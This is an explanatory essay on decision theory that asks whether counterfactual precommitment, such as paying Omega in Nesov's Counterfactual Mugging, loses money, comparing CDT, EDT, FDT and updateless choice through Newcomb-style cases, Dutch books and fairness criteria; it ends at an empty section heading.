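# Does Counterfactual Precommitment Lose Money in Realistic Situations?

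## What counterfactual precommitment is, and what it means to lose by it

Counterfactual precommitment means acting as you would have committed to act beforehand, even though you never made the commitment, and even when the benefit would have come only if events had gone differently. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences. Defenders say that agents who act this way end up richer on average, while critics say that they pay and get nothing in return. Some of this disagreement is real, and some comes from using "lose" in different senses.

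*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) introduced the standard case on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early discussion. Omega, an honest and near-perfect predictor, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You are free to refuse, and your choice will affect nothing else in your life.

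Before the toss, heads and tails are equally likely. Someone who would pay on tails receives $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails, so their expected gain is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Someone who would refuse gets $0 either way. Once the coin has landed tails, however, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing.

Nesov set up the problem to exclude easy answers. Omega is honest, so the offer is not a swindle. The deal happens only once, so paying cannot improve your reputation or how you are treated later. You first hear of the game after the coin toss, when it is too late to sign an agreement to pay. In a postscript, he asks readers to assume that the coin lands tails in practically all the parallel worlds of quantum mechanics, so they cannot take comfort in richer copies of themselves elsewhere.

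The puzzle would mostly disappear if Omega repeated the offer regularly. According to LessWrong's reference entry on the case, even an agent who cares only about the effects of its acts would then seem to have a reason to pay, because paying would improve its chance at the $10,000 in the next round. The entry also reports general agreement that anyone who can commit in advance should do so. The dispute is about whether someone who didn't commit in advance should pay.

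### Binding, disposition and counterfactual precommitment

Actual precommitment is a step that removes or penalises a later option. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls this binding and requires the commitment to be irrevocable. In a softer example from Nesov, if you had advance notice, you could sign a contract with a third party under which you forfeit $1,000 if you turn Omega down. Refusing on tails would then cost $1,000 and paying would cost $100, so ordinary theories of rationality would favour paying.

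Actual precommitment only helps in problems that haven't started yet. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an agent that judges acts only by their effects and can rewrite its own decision procedure. At any moment, it would choose a rewrite that does well in every predictor problem that starts later. But it would still do badly in problems that had already started, such as Omega's game, which has started by the time you learn of it.

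A person can be disposed to pay Omega the $100 without having precommitted to it, perhaps out of generosity or habit, or because they misunderstood the offer. Omega predicts only whether they would pay, so on heads they collect $10,000 like any other payer. One reader who replied to Nesov used the value of the disposition to argue for paying, saying that if you want to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens, then when Y happens you had better do X. Another reader objected that the coin has already landed, so the even chance that made the disposition attractive no longer exists.

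The objection has some force. A man can be glad that his quick temper has kept bullies away for years and still see no reason to start a fight now. The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. A finding that generous or vengeful people prosper is about dispositions, and doesn't show whether anyone would do well by reasoning their way to the same behaviour.

An agent using counterfactual precommitment works out what it would have bound itself to do in its situation, and does it for that reason. It has not actually bound itself, and it does not rely on a trait it happens to have. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, call this the *ex ante* perspective, meaning what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier and possibly hypothetical time. In Nesov's case the earlier time has to be hypothetical,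 because you never knew the rules without also knowing how the coin had landed. You have to imagine knowing the rules but not the result of the toss.

### How the main decision theories answer Omega

Expected value, such as the $4,950 above, is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before an observation, here 50% for heads. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. Once you see tails, the probability of heads drops to zero, so the $10,000 no longer adds to the expected value. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, such as "pay if Omega asks, accept if Omega offers".

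An updateful agent picks the act that is best by its probabilities after updating. This is the ordinary picture of rational choice, and Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, describes it as one that privileges the time of decision. Its two main versions differ over what makes an act good:

- Causal decision theory (CDT) tells agents to choose the act with the best expected causal effects. On tails, paying causes you to be $100 poorer and causes nothing else, so a CDT agent refuses.
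- Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells agents to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If the coin were still unknown, learning that you are a payer would be excellent news. But you know it landed tails, and given tails the only news in paying is that you have lost $100. An EDT agent refuses as well.

Before the toss, though, either agent would see the value of agreeing to pay. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that the agent favours a plan it will not carry out when the time comes.

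Functional decision theory (FDT) has the agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside a predictor. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which agree on every sum although neither causes the other's answer. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses among whole policies. Such an agent pays Omega on tails, because Omega finds the same output, "pay on tails", when the coin lands heads and Omega checks whether to hand over the $10,000.

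Updateless choice is the most direct expression of counterfactual precommitment. An updateless agent picks the policy that is best by its prior and follows it whatever it observes. Dai (2009) proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a few months after Nesov's post, and used the mugging as the first worked example. Dai's agent starts with $100. A payer ends with $0 when Omega asks for the money and $10,100 when Omega rewards it, which averages $5,050. A refuser keeps its $100 in both cases. Paying is therefore better by $4,950 on average, the same as in Nesov's version. Dai adds the condition that choosing to pay must make it sufficiently more likely that Omega predicted payment.

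Despite what the name suggests, an updateless agent responds to evidence whenever a policy of responding has higher expected value under its prior. In another of Dai's examples, an agent has to give the probability that each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls will be red. The policy with the best average score is to state the fraction of red balls among those remaining, which is the same answer an updateful agent would give. The two agents differ in cases like the mugging, where somebody else's behaviour depends on what the agent would do in a branch that may never happen.

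A drawback of counterfactual precommitment, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) put it in *Embedded Agency*, is that doing what an earlier self would have committed to only makes sense if that self could foresee every situation. Real agents think of new possibilities as they go along, so they can face situations that their earlier selves never conceived of and left no instructions for.

### Newcomb's problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker

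Two older cases come up constantly in this literature, and people often cite them as if they supported paying Omega. They are easier cases.

In Newcomb's problem, a clear box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If she is equally accurate for everyone, people who take one box average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and people who take both average $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. A CDT agent takes both because the contents are already fixed. EDT and FDT agents take only the closed box. Philosophers have argued about the problem since Nozick published it in 1969, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that it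 could plausibly arise in the real world.

Even here, it can matter when the agent imagines committing itself. Suppose the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. Cooper and colleagues point out that a CDT agent who imagines committing itself at any time after birth will still plan to take both boxes, because no commitment made that late could affect the prediction. So what you would have bound yourself to do isn't well defined until someone specifies when you would have made the commitment and which decision theory you would have used.

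In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city in return for $1,000, to be withdrawn from a cash machine on arrival. She cannot enforce the bargain, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy and helps only those whose promise she believes. Yudkowsky and Soares count death as a loss of $1,000,000. Once safe in the city, CDT and EDT agents would see no benefit in paying. They know this in the desert, so they cannot promise sincerely, and the driver usually leaves them there. If she misjudges sincere and insincere promises equally often, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average, compared with $990,000 for people who would not.

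In both stories, the person who gives up $1,000 gains in the situation they are actually in. The one-boxer nearly always gets the million, and the hitchhiker at the cash machine is alive. But someone who pays Omega after tails has received nothing and never will. All of the gain goes to a possible self who saw heads, and the payer knows that this self does not exist.

A hitchhiker who has reached the cash machine is already safe and gains nothing from that point on by paying, but people who would refuse to pay hardly ever get that far. Omega, by contrast, puts its question on tails to payers and refusers alike. Demski draws the same distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, calling cases "all-upside" if the updateless chooser gains in the very situation at hand and "mixed-upside" if they are like the mugging. Demski adds that one can build decision theories that handle the all-upside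 cases and still refuse Omega. So an argument for paying the driver, or for taking one box, is not automatically an argument for paying Omega.

In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares six theories on this problem. The updateful forms of CDT, EDT and FDT all take both boxes, while the updateless forms leave the $1,000. The willingness to honour a commitment one never made therefore comes from not updating, rather than from FDT's unusual view of what a choice controls, so an objection to that view need not apply to counterfactual precommitment.

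Mixed-upside cases can arise without a stranger who tosses a coin and gives away money. Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game they treat as equivalent to the mugging. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob's payoffs reward him for stating his true belief, and he is good at working out how Alice reasons.

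Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says zero and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer a high card from her silence, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws one. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents each time. Keeping quiet with a low card therefore costs Alice 25 cents, but the same policy would have saved her 75 cents if she had drawn a high card.

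### Four meanings of losing money

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors frequently claim one decision theory outperforms another without defining good performance. The complaint applies to this dispute because "the payer loses money" can mean at least four things.

**In the branch that occurred**, the coin landed tails, so the payer is down $100 and the refuser is not. A household that pays for fire insurance and never has a fire is also out of pocket, but that alone does not show that buying insurance was a losing practice. Counting only tails leaves out the heads cases, in which the same readiness to pay brings in $10,000. A critic can answer that someone who knows the coin did not land heads should not count those cases. That is a serious position about what to do on tails, but it has no bearing on how payers and refusers compare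 over many tosses.

**On average by the agent's prior**, the payer is ahead by $4,950. The figure would shrink if the prior gave real weight to something like No-mega, an invented predictor who rewards people for refusing Omega, but the updateless agent would take that into account when it picked its policy. Success by this measure is less impressive than it sounds, because an updateless agent chooses whichever policy scores best by its own prior. If it can calculate the expected payoffs, and payoffs depend only on policy, it can hardly fail to score highest. *Two Types of Updatelessness* acknowledges that in mixed-upside cases the claim to a higher expected value depends entirely on one's prior.

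Paying can lose money **on average by true frequencies** if your prior is wrong. Suppose you believe the coin is fair, but it lands heads once in 200 tosses. Paying then averages 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50, while your prior gives an expected gain of $4,950. This is closest to what people normally mean by a losing strategy, and it is the kind of loss a critic most needs to show. A systematic loss is a lower average payoff than a rival procedure gets over the whole range of situations tested, including the branches that went well.

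Sjölander offers one way to make such a comparison precise, which is to suppose that everyone in a population follows a given theory and average what they actually receive. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers each gain an extra $1,000 but lose an average of $1,000,000 × Δ, where Δ is how much more likely the predictor is to leave the closed box empty for two-boxers than for one-boxers. Two-boxers therefore come out ahead only if Δ is smaller than one in a thousand. If the predictor's forecast does not respond to the theory people follow, Δ is zero and the two-boxers win. Which theory makes more money here thus depends on a fact about the predictor that one could in principle measure.

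A procedure can lose in this sense even though every choice looks right to the agent making it. Meacham recounts an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. An EDT agent told it will win would rather win $2 than $1, and one told it will lose would rather lose $1 than $2, so it bets on the Red Sox every time and should expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees every time and should expect to win $7.

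Philosophers disagree about whether a lower average also shows bad reasoning. The argument that it does is called "why ain'cha rich?" Defenders of CDT usually reply that a predictor who rewards irrational people will make irrational people rich. *When to take one box, when to take two* goes further and holds that, in its concrete version of Newcomb's problem, "why ain'cha rich?" would count against FDT as much as against CDT, if it counts at all.

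Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne offer a different defence. They argue that a disaster doesn't count against a theory if it happens only to agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham rejects this principle. Someone who accepts it could say that the refuser's missing $4,950 shows the value of a contract, not that refusing on tails was a mistake. But accepting the principle doesn't change the averages, which determine whether anyone systematically loses.

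An agent **loses with certainty** if it ends up behind a rival however the coin lands. LessWrong describes a symmetrical version of the mugging, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent that refuses to pay loses with certainty. Omega asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. A payer ends up with $9,900 in either case, and a refuser ends up with nothing. In Nesov's original case, neither loses with certainty, because the payer is behind on tails and the refuser is behind on heads.

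## What proofs and betting arguments show

If an agent picks the policy with the highest average payoff under its prior, no rival can average more under that prior. This is easy to prove, and the proof is useful mainly because it shows which assumptions the result needs. Anyone who wants to show that counterfactual precommitment loses money has to find a case where one of those assumptions fails.

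### The no-loss result

Let *s* stand for everything that the agent's policy does not settle, such as how the coin landed and how Omega makes its predictions. Let *P*(*s*) be the prior probability of *s*, and let *u*(*s*, π) be the payoff to an agent with policy π if *s* is the case. The average payoff of π is then

*V*(π) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *u*(*s*, π)

where the sum runs over every possible *s*. An updateless agent chooses a policy *a* that makes *V* as large as possible. Any rival policy *b* was also available, so *V*(*a*) ≥ *V*(*b*), which completes the proof.

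An updateful rival picks an act after seeing what happens, but its responses to the various things it might see still amount to a policy, and the updateless agent could have chosen that policy. Guaranteed losses are impossible for the same reason. If *b* paid more than *a* whatever *s* turned out to be, *b* would also pay more on average, so the agent would have chosen *b*.

In most situations, an agent loses nothing by updating. When the payoff after each observation depends only on what the agent does after that observation, the best policy is to take the best act after each one, which an updateful agent already does. Omega's offer is an exception, because what the agent would do on tails affects what it receives on heads.

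MacDermott and colleagues calculate average payoffs for the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Agents who take both boxes on seeing the million average $11,000, because the million is rarely there. If they could bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000 behind whenever they saw the million, they would average $990,010. An agent that never had the chance to bind itself also averages $990,010 if it acts as it would have bound itself to act.

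The proof also assumes that a best policy exists, which can fail when there are infinitely many options. Meacham discusses a case called Satan's Apple, in which Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on forever. Each piece is worth its size to her, but accepting infinitely many gets her expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. Taking any given piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others, so if she decides piece by piece, she takes them all and ends up at 1 − 10 = −9. Declining everything would have left her at 0. No policy is best, because she could always do slightly better by stopping one piece later. But a policy of stopping after 100 pieces gets her almost 1, so choosing by policy still beats choosing piece by piece.

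### How a loss can still arise

Each part of the argument can fail. The prior *P* may be wrong, the payoff *u* may depend on more than the facts and the policy, the agent may not follow the policy that maximises *V*, or the person evaluating the agent may use a measure other than *V*.

If the prior is wrong, the agent has maximised the wrong average. Its shortfall against a rival policy, measured by the true frequencies, is at most the amount by which the prior undervalued the rival plus the amount by which it overvalued the chosen policy. This limit can be much larger than the actual shortfall. In the earlier example of a coin that lands heads once in 200 tosses, a payer who thinks the coin is fair overvalues paying by $4,999.50 per game but loses only $49.50 per game on average.

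Payoffs that depend on something besides the policy create a different problem. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to construct, for any decision theory, a case in which its followers get less than other people can. Call the theory XDT. You may take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Whoever set up the boxes put $2,000 in the opaque one if XDT forbids taking it, and otherwise left it empty. If XDT requires taking the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while people who follow some other theory can take the opaque box and get $2,000. If XDT requires taking the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while others can take the $1,000.

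Nobody in this story checks which theory you hold, and anyone who takes a given box gets the same contents. But an XDT follower could switch boxes only if XDT had given different advice, and then the contents would have been different too. So the value of taking the opaque box depends on whose theory recommends it. One reply Skalse considers is that the XDT follower and the outsider face different problems, because each can predict their own choice and so they hold different beliefs. Whether or not that reply is right, the same kind of story can be built against every theory, so a loss of this kind is not evidence against counterfactual precommitment in particular.

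An agent can also miscalculate and pick the wrong policy, or pick the right one and fail to carry it out. In an example from Meacham, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to give in and drink if she goes. The best plan is to go and stay sober, but since she won't keep to it, she does better to stay at home. Failing to follow through does less harm with Omega, because Omega predicts what you would actually do. Someone who resolves to pay but would back out at the last moment is therefore no worse off than someone who never intended to pay.

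The remaining possibility is to count only the branch where things went badly. The result guarantees that the payer's total is at least as high as the refuser's, but not that the payer does as well in every branch. On tails the payer is $100 behind, even if the agent makes no mistake. Game theorists face a similar choice of score when they study players who forget what they have already done. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) compares measuring a player's gains from the current situation onwards with measuring them from before the game began. It favors the second for teams and artificial agents, partly because the first would require the player to form beliefs about being in situations that its strategy never reaches. What the player would do in those situations makes no difference to its average from the start.

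That is a good reason for game theorists to use the earlier standpoint, but it won't persuade a critic who is facing Omega. The coin did land tails, so the critic's situation has actually arisen.

### Hedging with a side bet

Some defenders of paying have tried to turn the average gain of $4,950 into a certain one. Suppose that a payer and a refuser can both bet on Omega's coin at even odds before it lands. The refuser bets *X* dollars on heads, and so ends up with *X* on heads and −*X* on tails. The payer bets *X* − 5,050 on heads or, if that number is negative, bets 5,050 − *X* on tails. The payer's results are then:

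- On heads, 10,000 + (*X* − 5,050) = *X* + 4,950.
- On tails, −100 − (*X* − 5,050) = −*X* + 4,950.

The payer finishes exactly $4,950 ahead of the refuser whether the coin lands heads or tails. The payer's two outcomes differ by $10,100, so betting half of that, $5,050, on tails makes them equal. For example, if the refuser doesn't bet, the payer bets $5,050 on tails and has $4,950 whatever happens, while the refuser has nothing.

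The refuser can't do the same thing in reverse. An even bet on the coin adds as much to one of a person's two outcomes as it takes from the other, so it doesn't change their sum. That sum is $9,900 for the payer and $0 for the refuser, so whatever even bets the two make, the payer is ahead on at least one side of the coin.

The size of the certain gain in this argument depends on the odds a bookmaker offers. Suppose the bookmaker trades tickets worth $1 on heads at a price of *q* dollars each. The payer sells 10,100 of them and ends up with 10,100*q* − 100 dollars whether the coin lands heads or tails. That is a gain of $4,950 when *q* is 0.5 and a loss of $49.50 when *q* is 0.005. The bet turns an average result into a certain one of the same amount, so it can't show that the payer's prior was right.

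A more serious objection is that the bet can't be placed in Nesov's case. You first hear of the game after the toss, and nobody will give you even odds on a coin that you both know landed tails. Knowing in advance only about the coin toss would not have helped, because the size of the bet depends on Omega's $10,000 and $100. If you had known the whole game in advance, you could have signed a contract to pay, but an updateful agent would have signed it too and could then have hedged in the same way.

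The side-bet argument applies only to someone who knows about the game beforehand and can bet on the coin, but can't bind themselves to pay. That person gives up a guaranteed $4,950. The argument also shows why a third party might prefer payers. A backer who heard of the game before the toss and kept the proceeds could use the bet to guarantee $4,950 from a payer, but could make nothing from a refuser. Someone already facing Omega after tails has no backer and no bet, so the argument gives them no new reason to pay.

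### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

No bet is necessary in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and pays $10,000 if you would have paid on the other side. There are four possible policies:

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
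| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The name comes from the way the two sides of the coin interact. Whichever side you see, refusing saves you $100 if you treat your answer on the other side as settled, so someone who reasons like this on both sides never pays. Unlike with the side bet, you can first hear about the case after the coin has landed and still be better off, in the real world, for being someone who pays.

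Defenders take this as a counterexample to the principle that you should consider only possibilities consistent with what you know. Following it appears to cost you $9,900 in the branch you care about.

Critics reasonably reply that you can pay in the prisoner's dilemma out of self-interest. You and the person you would have been had the coin landed differently reason in much the same way, so your paying is strong evidence that you would have paid there too. Omega then gives the $10,000 to you, the person who actually exists. You can pay to get that money, much as you might take one box in Newcomb's problem, without caring about people who might have existed. In the original mugging the payer gets nothing back, so someone can consistently pay in the prisoner's dilemma and refuse in the mugging.

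One suggested repair is to ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads. The two situations then differ, so paying in one no longer automatically means paying in the other.

The repair helps only a little. With $10,000 at stake, a person who would pay $100 would very probably pay $200 as well, so each answer is still good evidence about the other. The case refutes the broad principle that branches you know to be unreal can never matter to your choice, but it doesn't refute the narrower view that you should pay only when somebody real will benefit.

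Some philosophers try to show that the agent's choice benefits someone real by supposing that the predictor simulates the agent. Cooper and colleagues study this approach for CDT agents in general. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who thinks it is equally likely to be the real chooser or the simulation expects $499,500 more from taking one box, because the simulation's choice to take one box causes the predictor to fill it. They prove that, given a suitable theory of what agents should believe about whether they are simulations, a CDT agent can accept the policy that is best to adopt in advance, provided that the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy.

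A similar calculation for the mugging favours paying by the familiar $4,950. But it requires Omega to falsely tell a simulated person that the coin landed tails, and Nesov's Omega is honest. It also requires the simulated person to care about money that someone else will receive.

### A proof of loss against causal decision theory

One successful proof of loss is in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), which describes an offer designed to take money from CDT agents. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and both she and the buyer know this.

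Whichever box the buyer chooses has a 25% chance of containing $3. Buying therefore loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), and walking away costs nothing.

A CDT agent buys anyway. It treats the contents as fixed, and it knows that at least one box contains money, because the seller cannot have predicted that it would buy both. So its probabilities that each box contains money add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 50% or higher. It expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box. As soon as it has paid, it learns which box it chose, agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, and regrets the purchase.

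Oesterheld and Conitzer stress that the buyer loses voluntarily. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent ends up with less than it might have had, but it pays nothing to play. In their scenario, the agent could have kept its dollar, and the seller makes a profit, so she has a reason to seek out CDT agents.

A second offer turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A CDT agent foresees that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. Refusing both offers would have cost nothing. A set of deals that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

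The seller does not have to be an especially good predictor. If she is right slightly more than half the time, she can still make money by lowering the prize to a little over $2. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to an online rock-paper-scissors program that, by October 2020, had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. A buyer who could randomize unpredictably would escape the basic trap, though the seller could respond by emptying the boxes whenever she saw the buyer toss a coin.

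### Has anyone done the same to a counterfactual precommitter?

An updateless agent that knows the seller's accuracy turns down both of her offers, because buying nothing has the best average payoff. Nobody appears to have built a comparable trap for an updateless agent with an accurate prior, and the no-loss result explains why. If walking away without losing anything is always one of the agent's available policies, the agent will never choose a policy with a lower average payoff.

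One version of counterfactual precommitment does lose money to the seller. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a repair they call policy-CDT, which follows the plan CDT would have committed to earlier. In the two-day version of the problem, policy-CDT refuses to pay the $0.20, because buying nothing is better than paying to buy nothing. But the simple version has only one decision, so policy-CDT behaves like ordinary CDT, buys a box and loses $0.25 on average.

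Timing is again the problem, because the agent imagines committing itself after the seller has filled the boxes. If it imagined committing before the prediction, it would see that buyers lose money and would buy nothing.

Choosing that earlier moment is awkward, as another of their examples shows. On Thursday you decide whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans your brain, and on Saturday you face Newcomb's problem. If policy-CDT goes by what you would have committed to before your first decision, it takes one box on Saturday, but only because you had to decide about the peppermint before the scan.

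Updateful EDT is also vulnerable to a Dutch book. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) uses a thought experiment in which Beauty may wake several times without remembering earlier awakenings. An EDT agent reasons that if she accepts a bet now, she accepts it on every other awakening too, and a bookmaker can exploit this.

Economists have used commitment to a plan as protection against exploitation by a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone paying for what they could have kept. Preferences that depart from expected utility can expose people to such trades. In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jaffray (2013) proposes ways for such a person's successive selves to cooperate on one plan. These prevent money pumps and other choices that are worse than an available alternative whatever happens.

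*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an essay on updateless decision theory, gives the nearest thing to a money pump against an updateless agent. A coin has landed tails, and Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of that same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. Judged by the agent's prior probabilities, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first, so the agent keeps paying forever.

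After a year the payer is down $5,200 and knows the money will never come back. If the coin had landed heads, the same policy would have brought in $520,000, so on average it beats refusing by $257,400. *Money-Pump Arguments* sets a stricter test, which requires the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what decisions it would face. This case does not meet that test, because even someone who knew about Omega's weekly visits before the toss could not have had the chance of $520,000 for free.

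The single-toss case is still the most uncomfortable one for defenders. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, an agent who paid would soon see some heads and grow rich. With a single toss, an agent who loses will never receive the gain that is counted in the average. The essay suggests that agents should perhaps eventually act as though they had updated on any given fact, which would end the payments. It also grants that, if you trust the prior, being updateless is optimal wherever updating is, and in some other cases.

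### The 2026 optimality theorems

Sjölander (June 2026) proves that a different theory, personal decision theory (PDT), is the best possible under certain conditions. The measure is again the average payoff when everyone in a population follows a given theory. PDT tells each agent to choose the act that would bring that particular agent the highest payoff, while Sjölander's version of CDT picks the act with the best average effect across the population.

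Suppose smoking would make 60% of people better off and 40% worse off, and each person scores 1 for making the choice that is better for them and 0 for making the worse one. If everyone follows this version of CDT, everyone smokes and the average score is 0.6. If everyone follows PDT, each person makes the choice that is better for them and the average is 1.

The theorems rest on two assumptions. The first is that agents have correct beliefs about whatever their theory requires them to maximise. This is extremely demanding for a PDT agent, which must know exactly what it would receive from every available act. The second is that a theory affects people's payoffs only through the acts it leads them to choose. A theory that made its followers miserable by encouraging too much introspection would violate this assumption.

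Under both assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that has everyone perform the same act, such as EDT, and PDT does at least as well as every theory. The result for PDT follows because each PDT agent receives the most that any act could bring it, so no other theory can have a higher average.

Sjölander's model has a single act and no policy that assigns different acts to different observations, so this result does not prove that agents should always use everything they know and therefore refuse Omega. The second assumption also rules out the relevant cases. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may respond to the theory that people follow, so the theory affects their payoffs other than through their acts. Sjölander notes that the optimality theorem does not apply there. It does not apply to the Omega case either.

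Sjölander's measure of performance applies to the mugging, even though the theorem does not. A population of payers does better by that measure than a population of PDT agents, who keep the $100 once they know the coin landed tails.

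## What makes a test case fair and realistic

Skalse's boxes show that anyone can invent a case where followers of a given decision theory do badly. So a case where counterfactual precommitment loses counts against it only if the case is a reasonable test. Philosophers have proposed several standards for a reasonable test, but mostly while arguing about Newcomb's problem, so applying them to the decision whether to pay Omega takes some work.

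### Payoffs that ignore the agent's reasons

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. A problem in which a mind reader fines people for following FDT would be unfair. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor doesn't care why people take one box, as long as they do it predictably.

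In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) defends nearly the same requirement with a medical comparison. If someone poisons every patient who receives a flu drug and nobody else, those patients will do worse than patients on a placebo, but doctors learn nothing about the drug from that. Likewise, a demon who kills CDT agents provides no evidence about CDT. Greene also rejects the complaint that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, because the predictor rewards people she expects to take one box, whether they have good reasons, bad reasons or none.

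The difficulty is with the words "the problem at hand". *How can we compare decision theories?*, a LessWrong post, points out that any two different theories, A and B, must recommend different acts in some situation. Suppose Omega simulates you in such a situation and then offers you a choice of two envelopes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if you acted as B recommends in the simulation, and nothing otherwise. Omega has looked only at your behaviour, but A's followers can never get more than $1,000. Newcomb's Revenge, a case in Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, works similarly.

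Requiring payoffs to depend only on behaviour in the agent's actual situation would exclude such cases, but it would also exclude the counterfactual mugging, because on heads Omega pays people for what they would do on tails. A defender of paying who accepts rewards for behaviour in other situations has to accept punishments for it too. It seems better to allow both and ask how often each occurs. A problem is then fair if its payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, and not on the reasoning behind it.

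Some problems are still hard to classify as fair or unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game in which players are punished for acting as a copy of an FDT agent does. The FDT agent always loses this game, while a CDT agent might win. They would rather compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who is punished for acting as his own copy does. But they admit that they have no general method for turning a game that is unfair to one theory into a matching game that is unfair to another.

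### Testing a decision theory like a drug

Greene treats a comparison of decision theories as an experiment. A decision theorist should vary what people do, or how they decide, and measure how well they fare on average, much as a pharmacist varies the drug and measures the disease. These are thought experiments, so the averages come from the description of the case rather than from observing real people.

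The procedure is to describe what the agent believes, imagine a world in which those beliefs are accurate, and work out the average payoffs in that world. The second step is easy to overlook. For example, Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem mentions only your enormous confidence in the predictor. You can't work out what one-boxers earn unless you also assume that this confidence is justified.

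The result depends on what the experimenter varies. Suppose she lets the predictor fill the boxes and then tells a random half of the participants to take one box and the rest to take two. The two-boxers will earn $1,000 more on average. If she instead assigns decision theories at random before the prediction, the predictor can respond to them, and people with a one-boxing theory will earn far more. Greene thinks disagreement about Newcomb's problem is mostly about which of these experiments matters.

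The same goes for Omega. If the experimenter waits until the coin lands tails and then tells a random half of the participants to pay, the payers end up $100 worse off than the others. If she turns a random half into payers before Omega makes its predictions, and counts both heads and tails, they end up $4,950 better off on average. If she does this after the predictions, and Omega didn't foresee it, they lose $100 on tails and gain nothing extra on heads. So anyone studying real behaviour needs to find out when people acquired their way of deciding, as well as what they did.

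Greene argues for varying theories because it would be odd for rationality to hold people back once abilities, beliefs and luck are equal. Greene accepts that this argument has a limit. If the predictor made up her mind before you were born, no theory you adopt can influence her. An experiment that varied your theory along with her prediction would then test whatever produced you rather than your theory.

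*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, an essay on LessWrong, takes the dependence on the experiment much further, listing eight things that "a better decision theory" could mean. One test is what would happen if a miracle changed someone's act at the last moment, in which case two-boxing does better. Others are how people who actually take one box fare, and what happens to programmers who build one theory or another into a machine. The essay concludes that there is probably no fact about which theory is best. That may be right about "best" in general, but we can still ask whether payers earn less than refusers, provided we say what varies between the two groups and when.

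### What the agent has to know

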